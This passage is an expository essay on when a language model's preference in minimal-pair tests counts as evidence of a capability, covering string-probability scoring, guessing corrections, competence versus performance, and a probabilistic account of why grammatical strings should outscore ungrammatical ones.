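# When does a minimal-pair preference count as evidence that a model has a capability?

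## What a minimal-pair test measures

A minimal-pair test checks what a language model has learned by comparing two strings, one correct and one incorrect, that differ in one controlled respect. The researcher records which string the model assigns a higher probability. The method comes from linguistics, where such pairs isolate a single rule of grammar, and most minimal-pair tests of language models are still about grammar. Many tests of factual and scientific knowledge, including some tests of dangerous knowledge, similarly supply alternatives and count how often the model favors the right one.

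Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*, a large collection of English minimal pairs, give this example:

- Rachelle had bought that chair.
- Rachelle had bought that chairs.

In English, *that* needs a singular noun. The first string obeys the rule, the second breaks it, and nothing else differs.

To score the pair, a researcher uses the one thing every language model computes. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Multiplying these probabilities along the string gives the string probability:

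P(string) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

The product gets very small very quickly, so researchers add logarithms instead:

log P(string) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2 | token 1) + …

Suppose the sums are −42.1 for the string with *chair* and −45.4 for the string with *chairs* (the numbers are illustrative). The difference, 3.3, is the margin. With natural logarithms, this margin makes the grammatical string about 27 times as probable as the other (e^3.3 ≈ 27). Both strings are extremely improbable, roughly one in two quintillion and one in fifty quintillion, as expected when the model has to spread its probability over every string it could produce.

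Most of the −42.1 has nothing to do with agreement. Both strings begin with *Rachelle had bought that*, which contributes the same amount to each sum, perhaps −33.0, and cancels when one sum is subtracted from the other. An unusual name like Rachelle lowers both sums equally. That leaves −9.1 for *chair* and the full stop, against −12.4 for *chairs* and the full stop. This cancelling is why researchers compare two matched strings rather than interpret the probability of one alone. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) argues formally that grammar should determine which string is more probable when both carry the same message.

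Comparing strings by average rather than total log-probability can change which one scores higher. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad suite of model tests, includes the BLiMP pairs but compares log-probability per token. This gives the same result as comparing sums if both strings have the same number of tokens. But suppose the model's vocabulary has *chair* as one token and splits *chairs* into two, so the strings have six and seven tokens. The averages are then −7.0 and −6.5, and the ungrammatical string scores higher. Sums have the opposite bias, toward strings with fewer tokens. Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, found that models do worse when the correct verb form splits into more pieces than the incorrect one.

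### Accuracy and margin

A single pair says little, so researchers run thousands. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the correct string gets the higher probability. Blind guessing would get half of them right, so the chance level is 50%. Jumelet and colleagues also report the average margin, counted as negative wherever the wrong string wins:

accuracy = (number of pairs with a positive margin) / (number of pairs)

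average margin = (sum of all margins) / (number of pairs)

Accuracy records only the sign of each margin, so a margin of 0.01 and a margin of 3.3 both count as one win. Niu and Penn (2020), in *Grammaticality and Language Modelling*, show that perfect accuracy can hide a weak correlation between a model's probabilities and grammaticality. They re-examined an experiment on reflexive pronouns that compared average scores for grammatical and ungrammatical strings. They picked out two cases with 100% accuracy, each with a different model and pronoun. The correlation between the probabilities and the grammaticality labels was 0.25 in one case and 0.73 in the other. In the case with the lower correlation, many individual strings were in the wrong order, but a few large differences put the averages in the right order.

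There is some evidence, but not much, that the margin reflects the model's confidence. Warstadt and colleagues tested whether accuracy rises with the size of the margin and found a mostly steady rise in only one of their four models, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, uses such margins well beyond grammar but leaves open whether they are a good measure of confidence.

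Accuracy also depends on which words the researcher chose. *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Newman, Ang and colleagues, 2021) explains this with a toy model that can follow *The keys to the cabinet* with only two verbs, *be* and *exist*. The model correctly makes *are* more probable than *is*, but wrongly makes *exists* more probable than *exist*. It scores 100% on a test that uses only *be* and 50% on a test that uses both verbs. If *are* and *exist* together have 70% of the probability, the same model will write a correct form 70% of the time.

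The gap shows up in real models too. On agreement pairs from BLiMP, Newman and colleagues measured 91% for GPT-2 with the original verbs. The figure fell to 75% when they substituted a list of more than a thousand verbs and weighted them equally, and to 82% when they weighted the verbs by how likely the model was to use them. So 91% is GPT-2's score on the verbs in the test, and a claim about agreement with any verb would need the 75% figure.

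### From one verb to 101 languages

The method in its current form goes back to *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016). They took sentences from Wikipedia, cut them off before a present-tense verb, and compared the probabilities of the singular and plural forms. After *The keys to the cabinet*, a model should give *are* a higher probability than *is*, even though the nearest noun is singular. Their language model, a small recurrent network, chose the wrong form in only 6.78% of cases, but most of the sentences had no misleading noun before the verb. In the hardest cases, which had several such nouns, the model did worse than chance.

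Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to two forms of a verb works only if the error is in a single word and the words before it determine which form is correct. In *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, Marvin and Linzen (2018) wanted to test pairs like *No students have ever lived here* and *Most students have ever lived here*. These sentences differ at the first word, but the second becomes ungrammatical only at *ever*. Marvin and Linzen therefore compared the probabilities of whole sentences, using about 350,000 pairs they built from templates.

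Whole-string scoring also counts the words after the critical one, which can affect the model's preference. Warstadt and colleagues point out that a model could favour *The cats are numerous* over *The cats is numerous* just because *numerous* often follows *are*, even if the model gives *is* a higher probability than *are* after *The cats*. When they compared the two scoring methods, the results were broadly similar, except that Transformer-XL did much worse on agreement under whole-string scoring.

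BLiMP widened the range of grammar tested, with 67 sets of 1,000 pairs covering 12 areas, from agreement to the placement of words like *ever*. GPT-2 scored 81.5%, and individual human judges scored 88.6%. Its multilingual successor, MultiBLiMP, has 128,321 pairs in 101 languages, but they all test agreement between a subject and its verb or participle. Jumelet and colleagues generated the pairs automatically from annotated corpora and tested 42 models. The two best large models, from Meta and Google, averaged 90.2%, and both reached about 99% on English. Nearly all the remaining room for improvement is in languages with little text online. Meta's model scored 97.8% on the most common tenth of the languages and 81.1% on the least common 60%.

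Google's Gemma 3 fell from 90.2% to 85.8% accuracy on MultiBLiMP after the further training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant. We can't tell from accuracy whether the model lost some grammar or the training shifted its probabilities for other reasons and left the grammar intact.

### Four formats for one piece of knowledge

Comparing string probabilities is one of four common formats for testing whether a model knows something. Researchers often treat results from one format as if they applied to another.

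| Format | What the model receives | What counts as correct | Chance level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| String-probability comparison | Each string on its own | The correct string is more probable | 50% |
| Prompted judgement | A question about one string or both | The right "yes" or "no", or "1" or "2" | 50% |
| Multiple choice with visible options | A question and a list of answers | The right option | 25% with four options |
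| Production | A question or an unfinished text | A correct answer in the model's own output | No fixed level |

In a prompted judgement, researchers ask the model about the sentences directly. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, use the question "Which of the following two sentences is more grammatically correct in English?" The model has to answer 1 or 2, and they run every pair in both orders in case it favours one number. To answer correctly, the model must not only know the grammar but also understand the question and match its answer to the right sentence. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, stress that the answer need not match the model's own string probabilities. A model can assign a higher probability to *Every child has studied* than to *Every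 child have studied* and still pick the wrong number.

Human and model percentages often appear in the same table, but they can come from different tasks. In Marvin and Linzen's human experiment, participants saw both sentences on the screen and chose the more acceptable one. The models scored each sentence without access to the other, so the human task looks more like a prompted judgement than a comparison of those scores.

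A production test doesn't give the model answers to choose from. In one of Hu and Frank's items, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the intuitive answer is $3. Suppose a model gives $1.50 a probability of 10%, gives $3 a probability of 5%, and spreads the rest over other continuations. In a forced choice between those two answers, it is right. If it has to write an answer, and samples it from these probabilities, it will write $1.50 one time in ten. The probabilities are the same in both tests, but the forced choice only requires $1.50 to be more probable than $3, while producing it reliably requires it to have a high probability.

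Multiple choice is the format that most resembles a minimal pair. The researcher supplies the alternatives in both, so both are forced choices with a known chance level. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* classifies BLiMP as multiple choice, with the two sentences as the options.

But ordinary multiple choice differs from a minimal-pair test in two ways. First, all the options appear in the prompt, so the model can compare them, rule some out, or be influenced by their order. Second, the options aren't matched. The members of a minimal pair share nearly every word, whereas four answers to a biology question may differ in length, vocabulary and general plausibility, any of which can reveal the right answer. Cloze scoring removes only the first difference, because the researcher hides the list and scores each candidate answer by its own probability after the question. As Katz notes, OpenAI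 used this kind of scoring in its evaluations of GPT-3, and a widely used testing toolkit includes it as a standard method.

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is the most important multiple-choice test for claims about dangerous capabilities. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) collected its 3,668 four-option questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity in *The WMDP Benchmark*. The test is a proxy because its questions cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need, but the researchers left out the most sensitive material.

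### Allowing for lucky guesses

An accuracy of 80% means different things with two options and with four, because guessing alone earns 50% in one case and 25% in the other. The standard correction for guessing puts both on one scale. Let k be the share of items to which the model knows the answer, and n the number of options. If the model gets every known item right and guesses blindly on the others, its expected accuracy p is

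p = k + (1 − k)/n

and solving for k gives

k = (p − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

With two options, an accuracy of 80% gives k = (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5, or 60%. Out of 100 pairs, the model identifies the correct option in 60 and chooses at random in the other 40, getting 20 of those right. With four options, the same accuracy gives a k of about 73%. On BLiMP, the correction lowers GPT-2's score from 81.5% to 63% and the human judges' score from 88.6% to 77%, which doubles the gap between them.

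School exams have long used the same arithmetic. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, describes it as subtracting a proportion of the wrong answers from the right ones. Under this scheme, examinees should leave a question blank if they would be guessing among all the options. A probability comparison has no blanks and, strictly speaking, no guesses, because the same model given the same two strings produces the same margin every time. For a minimal pair, "guessing" can only mean that the sign of the margin is unrelated to which string is correct.

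The formula makes the strong assumption that a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly among all the options. *using guess*, a guide to software for this kind of correction, gives a counterexample. Someone asked to pick out the prime minister of France may know only that one of the names belongs to the king of Sudan, and guess among the rest. Similarly, a model that can always rule out two of four options, and knows nothing more, will score about 50%. Applying the formula to that score gives an estimate that the model knows a third of the answers, when it doesn't know any of them outright.

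The assumption can also fail in the other direction. BLiMP's simplest model, which predicts each word from the four before it, scored 36.9% on the pairs about ellipsis (leaving out words that the context supplies). The correction turns that into −26%, but a share of answers can't be negative, so the model can't have been choosing at random. Its word statistics must assign higher probability to the ungrammatical string in most of those pairs.

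## What it means to say that a model has a capability

The correction for guessing assumes that a model either knows an answer or doesn't. In practice, people who say that a language model "can do" something may mean any of five things:

- Preference: its probabilities favour the right answer over the wrong ones a researcher supplies.
- Judgement: it picks out the right answer when someone asks.
- Production: it writes the right answer unaided.
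- Elicitability: it would write the right answer after better prompting or a modest amount of further training.
- Practical help: someone who uses it gets further with a real task than they would have without it.

A minimal-pair test measures preference directly. We have to infer the other four from it, and all five can differ on a single question.

### One question about a bus

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025), a study of facts that models encode but don't express, asked Google's Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 76.1%, "Volvo" 1.2% and "BMW Group" 0.1%. "Stellantis" (another carmaker), "BMW engines" and the full name "Volvo Buses" got almost nothing. The researchers counted both "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" as correct.

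Now suppose someone writes a four-option question with "Volvo", "BMW Group", "Stellantis" and "BMW engines", and uses cloze scoring. "Volvo" wins easily, at roughly ten times the probability of the runner-up. If the question has "BMW" instead of "Stellantis", the model gets it wrong, although its probabilities are exactly the same. So a preference is always relative to the alternatives on offer. Gekhman and colleagues deal with this by sampling many plausible answers from the model and comparing every correct answer with every incorrect one:

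K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer)

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs. Gemma's probabilities put three of them in the right order, so K is 0.375.

The researchers also asked the model to judge each answer and recorded the probability that it would call the answer true. "Volvo Buses" got 98.0% and "Volvo" 92.6%, but "BMW Group" also got 98.0% and "BMW" 94.1%. The high Volvo scores therefore don't show that the model knows the answer, even though it would get full marks on a test that asked only about Volvo.

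The model does badly when it has to produce the answer itself. It writes "BMW" about three times in four and "Volvo" about once in 80 attempts, and "Volvo Buses" didn't appear in 1,000 samples. Whether once in 80 counts as being able to answer depends on the threshold we choose. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on reasoning in language models, sets two thresholds on the probability of success. Below a tiny value ε, success is practically impossible, and above a chosen value δ, the model solves the problem reliably. When the probability is between the two, a success may be a lucky guess. A probability of 1.2% is in this range for any sensible δ. It is useless to someone who asks once, but someone who can check answers easily could draw 1,000 samples and expect about a dozen correct ones.

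The bus question also shows how a model can rank the right answer first among four options but hardly ever write it. Most of the remaining probability is on one popular wrong answer that wasn't one of the options, whereas in the coat price example it was spread over other continuations.

Elicitability is harder to settle. Gekhman and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal activations whether an answer was correct. On the bus question, it ranked both Volvo answers above all four wrong ones. On 9% of about 1,700 questions across three models, the model never wrote the true answer in 1,000 attempts, but the classifier still ranked it above every wrong candidate.

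The classifier was trained on other questions, so it can't have memorised these answers, and the result is good evidence that the activations contain the information. The result is weaker evidence that the model could be made to use that information. Using the classifier to choose among the sampled answers raised average accuracy only from 21.2%, the score for the model's default answers, to 23.7%. Accuracy reached 32.0% when the researchers added correct answers missing from the samples by hand, which requires already knowing those answers.

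*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on transferring capabilities between models, calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the activations while the model runs) can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training. My list also allows a little training, but the amount needs a limit. If we train almost any model on the sentence "Volvo Buses makes the B58", it will soon write the right answer, and we will have learned nothing about what it could do before.

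How much a model helps depends on the user as well as the model. Someone ordering parts for the bus would probably get the answer "BMW" and be worse off than if they had used a search engine. But even a model that always answered "Volvo Buses" would be little help to someone standing next to the bus, who could read the name on the front.

### Competence and performance

Part of this gap corresponds to Chomsky's (1965) distinction between competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, and performance, the use of language in real situations. Recorded speech is full of false starts and sentences that change course halfway, so it can't directly reflect what the speaker knows. The linguist has to work out the underlying rules from such speech. To do so, Chomsky imagined an ideal speaker who knows the language perfectly and is unaffected by memory limits, distraction or slips (quoted in Inference's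 *On Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*).

The distinction between competence and performance allows for errors that don't come from ignorance. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" but knows how to conjugate *swim*. Someone who speaks only English and can't follow a conversation in Mandarin does lack the knowledge. Both people fail, and we can't tell from the failure alone whether a person lacks the knowledge.

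Psychologists who study infants and animals change the test to find out whether a failure comes from a missing capability or from something else. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall. But they stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they do expect things to fall and simply have poor control of their hands. Chimpanzees may not have the right vocal tract for English, so researchers taught sign language to Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee raised among people. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the syntax. This is stronger evidence that he lacked the capability than a failure to speak would have been, because a limited vocal tract can't explain it.

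Firestone argues that comparisons between people and machines need the same care, and one of his examples is forced choice. Some image classifiers label certain patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle", which seems absurd to a person who can describe the image freely. But the classifier must choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone gave people a choice among such labels, they agreed with the machines more often than chance. They thought "crossword puzzle" was the best label available, not that they were looking at a crossword puzzle. We should read a language model's preference for one of two strings in the same way.

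Hu and Levy propose treating a language model's string probabilities as its competence and its answers to prompts as its performance. This fits cases like one in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), where a base model (one without chat training) can't answer in the format required by a false-belief test, which checks whether it can track what someone wrongly believes. Its probabilities for the possible completions may still show that it can.

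I think the proposal goes too far, though, because string probabilities have performance limits too. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes an experimental model that can repeat an internal processing step as many times as the researcher allows. The test sentence is about someone who tried to make lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, "but had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". After a few steps, the model wrongly prefers "jars". After more steps, it prefers "glow sticks". Only the amount of computation changes. If string probabilities were the competence, the model would have gained a competence just by running more steps.

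Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. This definition avoids the question of whether a model "knows" anything. But it doesn't specify which conditions are ideal, so any failure could be excused by calling the conditions less than ideal. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) also warns against a double standard, in which models must score almost perfectly while human errors are dismissed as mere performance. BLiMP's human judges missed more than a tenth of the pairs, but no one takes this as evidence that they lack part of English grammar.

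### What a model would do if it tried

Philosophers separate an ability from its display in a different way. On the conditional analysis, a person can do something if they would do it if they tried. A sleeping pianist can play the piano in this sense. A newer version treats an ability as a disposition to succeed when trying. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a disposition, a glass is fragile because it is disposed to break when struck, even if no one ever strikes it. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, argue that the dispositional version inherits some of the conditional analysis's problems.

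Philosophers have also adapted the conditional analysis to machine learning models. Roughly, a model can do X if, under some conditions (a prompt, a way of sampling and so on), it reliably succeeds at X whenever the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at doing X.

We use "directed at doing X" instead of "trying to do X", and we can test for it without assuming that the model wants anything. If the output is directed at doing X, it should change when the task changes and stay the same when only the wording changes. Suppose a prompt tells a model to reply "42" to everything and then asks for 6 × 7. The reply is correct, but the model would also reply "42" if we changed the question to 5 × 7. Multiplication doesn't explain the output, so the correct answer isn't evidence that the model can multiply.

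It's less clear what "trying" could mean in a minimal-pair test, where the model is only scored and writes no output to explain. I see three ways to apply the analysis anyway.

We could treat the preference itself as the output, and say that a model is trying if its preferences depend on agreement. For example, it should prefer *Rachelle had bought that chair* to *Rachelle had bought that chairs*. The preference should switch to *chairs* if we change *that* to *those*, but stay with *chair* if we change *Rachelle* to *Maria*. A model that passes many such checks has also got all those pairs right, so "trying" and "succeeding" become nearly the same thing. A model whose preferences ignore agreement would count as not trying, and we would have to throw out its failures. We could then never find that a model lacks the capability. At the very least, a test with many discarded items should count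 for little.

Alternatively, we could say that a language model is always trying to do what it was trained to do. For a base model, that means predicting text. Its preference for the grammatical string is then a by-product of good prediction. But if most people who write about some fact get it wrong, a model that is excellent at prediction will prefer the wrong answer.

The last option is to check whether the model's internal computation of the scores represents the relevant property, such as whether the noun is singular. A model could then count as trying and failing, since it could represent the noun's number correctly and still give the wrong form a higher probability for another reason, such as how common the word is. I find this the most promising of the three options, but it takes much more work than comparing two probabilities.

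People who can't try are also a problem for the analysis. Someone with a severe fear of heights might climb the ladder if she tried, but can't bring herself to try. Likewise, suppose training makes a chat model refuse a certain kind of request under every possible prompt. "If it tried, it would succeed" may still be true of the model. But "it can do this" sounds false if we mean production, and may be true if we mean elicitability.

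The phrase "some conditions" is worth keeping, whatever we make of "trying". It means that a model has the capability if it succeeds under at least one suitable set of conditions, even if it fails under others.

### The argument from success

Researchers who infer a capability from a minimal-pair score are making an argument like this:

1. The model prefers the right option.
2. Only the capability, or something that includes it, would explain this.
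3. So the model has the capability.

The words "or something that includes it" cover a model that gets agreement right as part of a wider command of English. The conclusion follows from the premises, and anyone can check the first premise by running the test. The argument depends mainly on the second premise, because it rules out every other explanation of the score.

Luck is the easiest explanation to rule out. Suppose a model with the capability gets each pair right 95% of the time, a model without it gets each right 50% of the time, and the pairs are independent. Twenty correct answers out of twenty are then about 376,000 times as likely from the model with the capability (0.95^20 / 0.5^20). But if the model without the capability has a shortcut that also works on 95% of these pairs, the ratio is 1, however many pairs of the same kind we add. To tell these two models apart, we need pairs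 on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

The plausibility of the second premise also depends on which capability the conclusion is about. If the conclusion is only that the model prefers one of these options to the others, there are hardly any other explanations to rule out. But the premise is often false if the conclusion is that the model can produce the answer without being given options. For example, Gemma would choose "Volvo" from four options that don't include "BMW", partly because "BMW", its top answer, is missing.

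### The argument from failure

The opposite inference looks like a mirror image:

1. The model shows no preference for the right option.
2. A model with the capability would show one here.
3. So the model lacks the capability.

Again, the second premise carries the argument, but it packs a lot into the word "would". A capability leads to a preference only if nothing gets in the way. If C is the capability and M1 to Mn are all the things that could hide it, what we are actually entitled to say is:

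if C, and none of M1, M2, …, Mn, then the model prefers the right option

When a model shows no preference, either it lacks the capability or something is keeping the capability from appearing in the test. To conclude that the model lacks the capability, we have to rule out everything that could keep it from appearing, and we need some reason to think our list of those things is complete.

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a failure always shows a lack of competence. They describe at least three other causes of failure. The test may make demands unrelated to the capability, such as understanding a question about grammar. The model may not get enough computation. Or one mechanism inside the model may interfere with another. For example, researchers who trained small networks on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) found that a network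 could contain a general method for adding while memorised answers still lowered its score on new problems.

An M can also be mundane. Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, gave a model further training and saw its score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fall by 47% to 25.14. The model often wrote the correct answer and then kept going, because a setting in the training code had stopped it from learning when to end a text. With that setting fixed and the same training data, the score was 66.44, higher than before the extra training. Anyone who had inferred a loss of reasoning ability from the drop would have been wrong, and probably wouldn't have considered that the model had failed to learn when to stop.

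Success, like failure, has an open-ended list of alternative explanations, so Millière and Rathkopf are right that neither is conclusive. Still, I think failure is harder to interpret. Researchers who suspect a particular shortcut can write pairs on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. But a model has a capability if it succeeds under some suitable conditions, and one failed test rules out only one set of them. Researchers who suspect that something is hiding a capability have to find conditions that reveal it, and if they find none, there may be others left to try.

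Failures can still be strong evidence that a model lacks a capability. Firestone describes a study in which Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks on simple drawings of shapes. The networks easily learned to tell whether two shapes were touching or whether one was inside the other, but they all stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. People learn one problem of this kind from six examples, yet the best network was still not significantly above chance on it after a million. Difficulty with the images or the format is a poor explanation, because the drawings were just as simple as in the tasks the networks had passed and there were only two possible answers. Firestone accepts that some other test might yet reveal the ability in such networks, but these results leave fewer explanations for the failure.

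The same approach works for minimal pairs. If a model scores 50% on every kind of pair, the scoring may be faulty. If it scores 95% on agreement and 50% on ellipsis, with strings of similar length and equally common words, the scoring evidently works, and it becomes much more plausible that the model has not learned ellipsis.

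## Why a grammatical sentence should be more probable than its ungrammatical partner

A low score on ellipsis counts against a model only if a model that had learned ellipsis would give the grammatical strings a higher probability than their ungrammatical partners. This isn't obvious for any part of grammar. A language model learns to predict text, and text depends on what people want to say as well as on grammar. Many grammatical sentences are too odd for anyone to write, and some ungrammatical ones appear online every day.

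### Two objections from linguistics

The best-known version of this worry is almost seventy years old. Chomsky (1957), in *Syntactic Structures*, compared two strings:

- Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.
- Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

*Colorless green ideas sleep furiously* and *Furiously sleep ideas green colorless* are both nonsense, but English speakers recognise that only the first is grammatical. They read it with the intonation of an ordinary sentence and remember it fairly easily, whereas they read the second as a list of unrelated words. Chomsky assumed that neither string, nor any part of either, had ever occurred in English, and concluded that any statistical model would rule out both on the same grounds. Similarly, a speaker may never have come across *whale* or *of* after *I saw a fragile*, but knows at once that only *whale* is grammatical there.

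He also claimed more broadly that if someone ranked all strings of a given length by how closely they statistically approximate English, grammatical and ungrammatical strings would be scattered throughout the list.

The first claim turned out to be wrong. Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, points out that it relies on an unstated assumption, that a statistical model must give zero probability to anything it hasn't seen. This is true of a model that only counts, but methods for reserving some probability for unseen events were in print by 1953. Pereira tried a very simple model that predicts each word from the previous one by way of 16 hidden word classes:

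P(next word | previous word) = sum over classes c of P(next word | c) × P(c | previous word)

With so few classes, the model has to treat many words alike, so it can learn that words like *green* come before words like *ideas* even if it has never seen *green ideas*. After training on newspaper text, it made Chomsky's grammatical string about 200,000 times as probable as the ungrammatical one.

Chomsky's second claim has held up better, and a version of it is now an objection to language models. Katzir (2023), in *Large Language Models and Human Linguistic Cognition*, argues that the distinction between likely and grammatical is "entirely foreign" to ChatGPT and similar models. People can tell that an unlikely sentence is correct or that a likely one is wrong. According to Katzir, a language model has only likelihood to use, so it will generally prefer a likely error to an unlikely but correct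 continuation. He asked ChatGPT whether "are" or "destroys" was the better next word after "The little duck that met the horses with the blue spots yesterday". It chose "are", although the subject is singular.

But Katzir's two verbs differ in meaning as well as in number. *Are* is one of the most common verbs in English, and ducks rarely destroy things. A choice between *is* and *are*, or between *destroys* and *destroy*, would have depended much more on grammar. Katzir also prompted the model for a judgement, which adds other difficulties. So the example shows that likelihood and grammar can conflict, but not that they always do. Hu and colleagues note that Katzir, in later work with Danny Fox, has accepted that the two may be close enough in some cases for probability to be informative. Hu and colleagues try to identify those cases.

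### Messages and errors

Hu and colleagues divide the writing of a sentence into two steps. The writer has a message m, which has some probability P(m) of being what a person wants to say. The writer then puts the message into words, either correctly (g = 1) or with an error (g = 0). The probability of a string s is the sum over every way it could have come about:

P(s) = sum over all m and g of P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

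A string is grammatical if it is the correct wording of some message, and ungrammatical otherwise. A reader can usually still guess what the writer of an ungrammatical string meant, because errors tend to stay close to the correct wording.

Katzir argues that probabilities have no place inside the grammar itself, and the set-up here is closer to his view than one might expect. In this set-up, a string either is or isn't the correct wording of a message, and the probabilities only describe what people want to say and how often they make mistakes.

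To say how often they slip, Hu and colleagues assume that each further error has a small probability, ε, and that there are K different errors a writer could make at each step. A writer then makes no error with probability 1 − ε, exactly one with probability ε(1 − ε), exactly two with probability ε²(1 − ε), and so on. Each particular error takes 1/K of the probability of its step. So the chance that someone with message m writes one particular string that is d errors away from the correct wording is

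P(s | m) ≈ (1 − ε) × (ε/K)^d

With d = 0, this gives 1 − ε, the chance of getting the sentence right.

They define a minimal pair in two stages. In a meaning-matched pair, s is the correct wording of a message m, s′ is ungrammatical, and a reader of s′ can be almost certain that the writer meant m, which means that P(m | s′, g = 0) > 1 − δ for some small δ. A minimal pair is a meaning-matched pair in which s′ is exactly one error away from s. This is stricter than the usual definition because it also depends on what people are likely to mean.

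### How the message cancels

Take the pair from BLiMP, *Rachelle had bought that chair* and *Rachelle had bought that chairs*. Suppose for now that anyone who writes either string has the same message in mind, about one particular chair. The first string takes no errors and the second takes one:

P(s) ≈ (1 − ε) × P(m)

P(s′) ≈ (1 − ε) × (ε/K) × P(m)

Dividing the first by the second gives

P(s) / P(s′) ≈ K/ε

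If ε is 0.01 and K is 10, the grammatical string is 1,000 times as probable as the ungrammatical one, a margin of about 6.9. These values are illustrative, but the ratio is large for any low error rate.

Because P(m) cancels, the oddness of the message doesn't affect the ratio within a pair. Suppose that the message of *Colorless green ideas sleep furiously* has a probability of 10^−20, and an everyday message like *He went to the store* has one of 10^−9. With one error in each, the strings have probabilities of about 10^−23 and 10^−12. The everyday sentence with an error is still a hundred million times as probable as Chomsky's grammatical one. This is why grammatical and ungrammatical strings are mixed together in any ranking by probability, and why Hu and colleagues found that string probability separates unpaired sentences poorly. Within each pair, though, the grammatical string is 1,000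 times as probable as the ungrammatical one.

### When the ungrammatical string should win

The assumption that only one message matters is rarely quite true. *Rachelle had bought that chairs* is one error away from *that chair*, but it is also one error away from *those chairs*. Some people who write it will have meant several chairs. If M¹ stands for all the messages whose correct wording is one error away from s′, the ratio becomes

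P(s) / P(s′) ≈ (K/ε) × P(m) / P(M¹)

If Rachelle is as likely to have bought several chairs as one, P(M¹) is twice P(m) and the ratio falls from 1,000 to 500, which still favors the grammatical sentence. The ratio also falls in most other agreement pairs, because changing either of the two mismatched words corrects the error. Sometimes the other correction is much more likely than the one the researcher had in mind, and then the ratio falls much further.

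Hu and colleagues illustrate this with the eight strings that combine *The* or *A*, *moon* or *moons*, and *emerge* or *emerges*. Three are grammatical: *The moon emerges*, *A moon emerges* and *The moons emerge*. People on Earth have far more reason to mention one moon than several.

Now consider the ungrammatical string *The moon emerge*. Changing the noun gives *The moons emerge*, and changing the verb gives *The moon emerges*. Suppose the message about one moon is r times as probable as the message about several. Ignoring double errors,

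P(*The moons emerge*) ≈ (1 − ε) × P(several moons)

P(*The moon emerge*) ≈ (1 − ε) × (ε/K) × (1 + r) × P(several moons)

The ungrammatical string is more probable whenever (1 + r) × ε/K is greater than 1. With ε = 0.01 and K = 10, this happens once r is over 999. If r is 2,000, the probabilities of the three strings compare like this:

| String | Probability relative to *The moons emerge* |
| --- | --- |
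| *The moon emerges* | 2,000 |
| *The moon emerge* (ungrammatical) | about 2 |
| *The moons emerge* | 1 |

In this example, a model that learned the statistics of the writers' text perfectly would make *The moon emerge* more probable than *The moons emerge*, even though the writers get agreement right 99% of the time.

GPT-2 does this. An ordinary minimal-pair test would count it as an agreement error, but the result may only reflect the fact that the Earth has one moon. Comparing *The moon emerge* with its more likely repair, *The moon emerges*, could show which explanation is right. With the same values of ε and K, the grammatical string should be at least 500 times as probable, however much the two messages differ in probability. Changing the noun could also help. People often mention several stars at once, so a model that has learned agreement should make *The stars emerge* more probable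 than *The star emerge*, even if it reverses the moon pair.

Hu and colleagues apply their own definition too loosely to this example. They count all 15 pairings of the three grammatical strings with the five ungrammatical ones as meaning-matched, and seven of these as minimal pairs, including *The moons emerge* and *The moon emerge*. But a reader of *The moon emerge* can't be almost certain both that the writer meant one moon and that the writer meant several. Each ungrammatical string can match at most one grammatical string, so there are at most five meaning-matched pairs. On the strict definition, the pair that GPT-2 reverses isn't a minimal pair, so the reversal doesn't contradict the theory. But such a pair is still hard for people who build tests to spot, because the two strings differ by a single letter and look perfectly matched.

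Other bad pairs are easier to spot, such as *Cordelia went to the store herself* and *He went to the store herself*. Only the first is grammatical, but "he" is a far more common subject than "Cordelia".

Hu and colleagues warn that loosely matched pairs can make a model's grammar look worse than it is, but such pairs can also make it look better. For example, a model that has learned nothing about agreement but has learned that *moon* is more common than *moons* will correctly prefer *The moon emerges* to *The moons emerges*.

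### What the derivation assumes

The approximations above depend on six assumptions, and each can fail:

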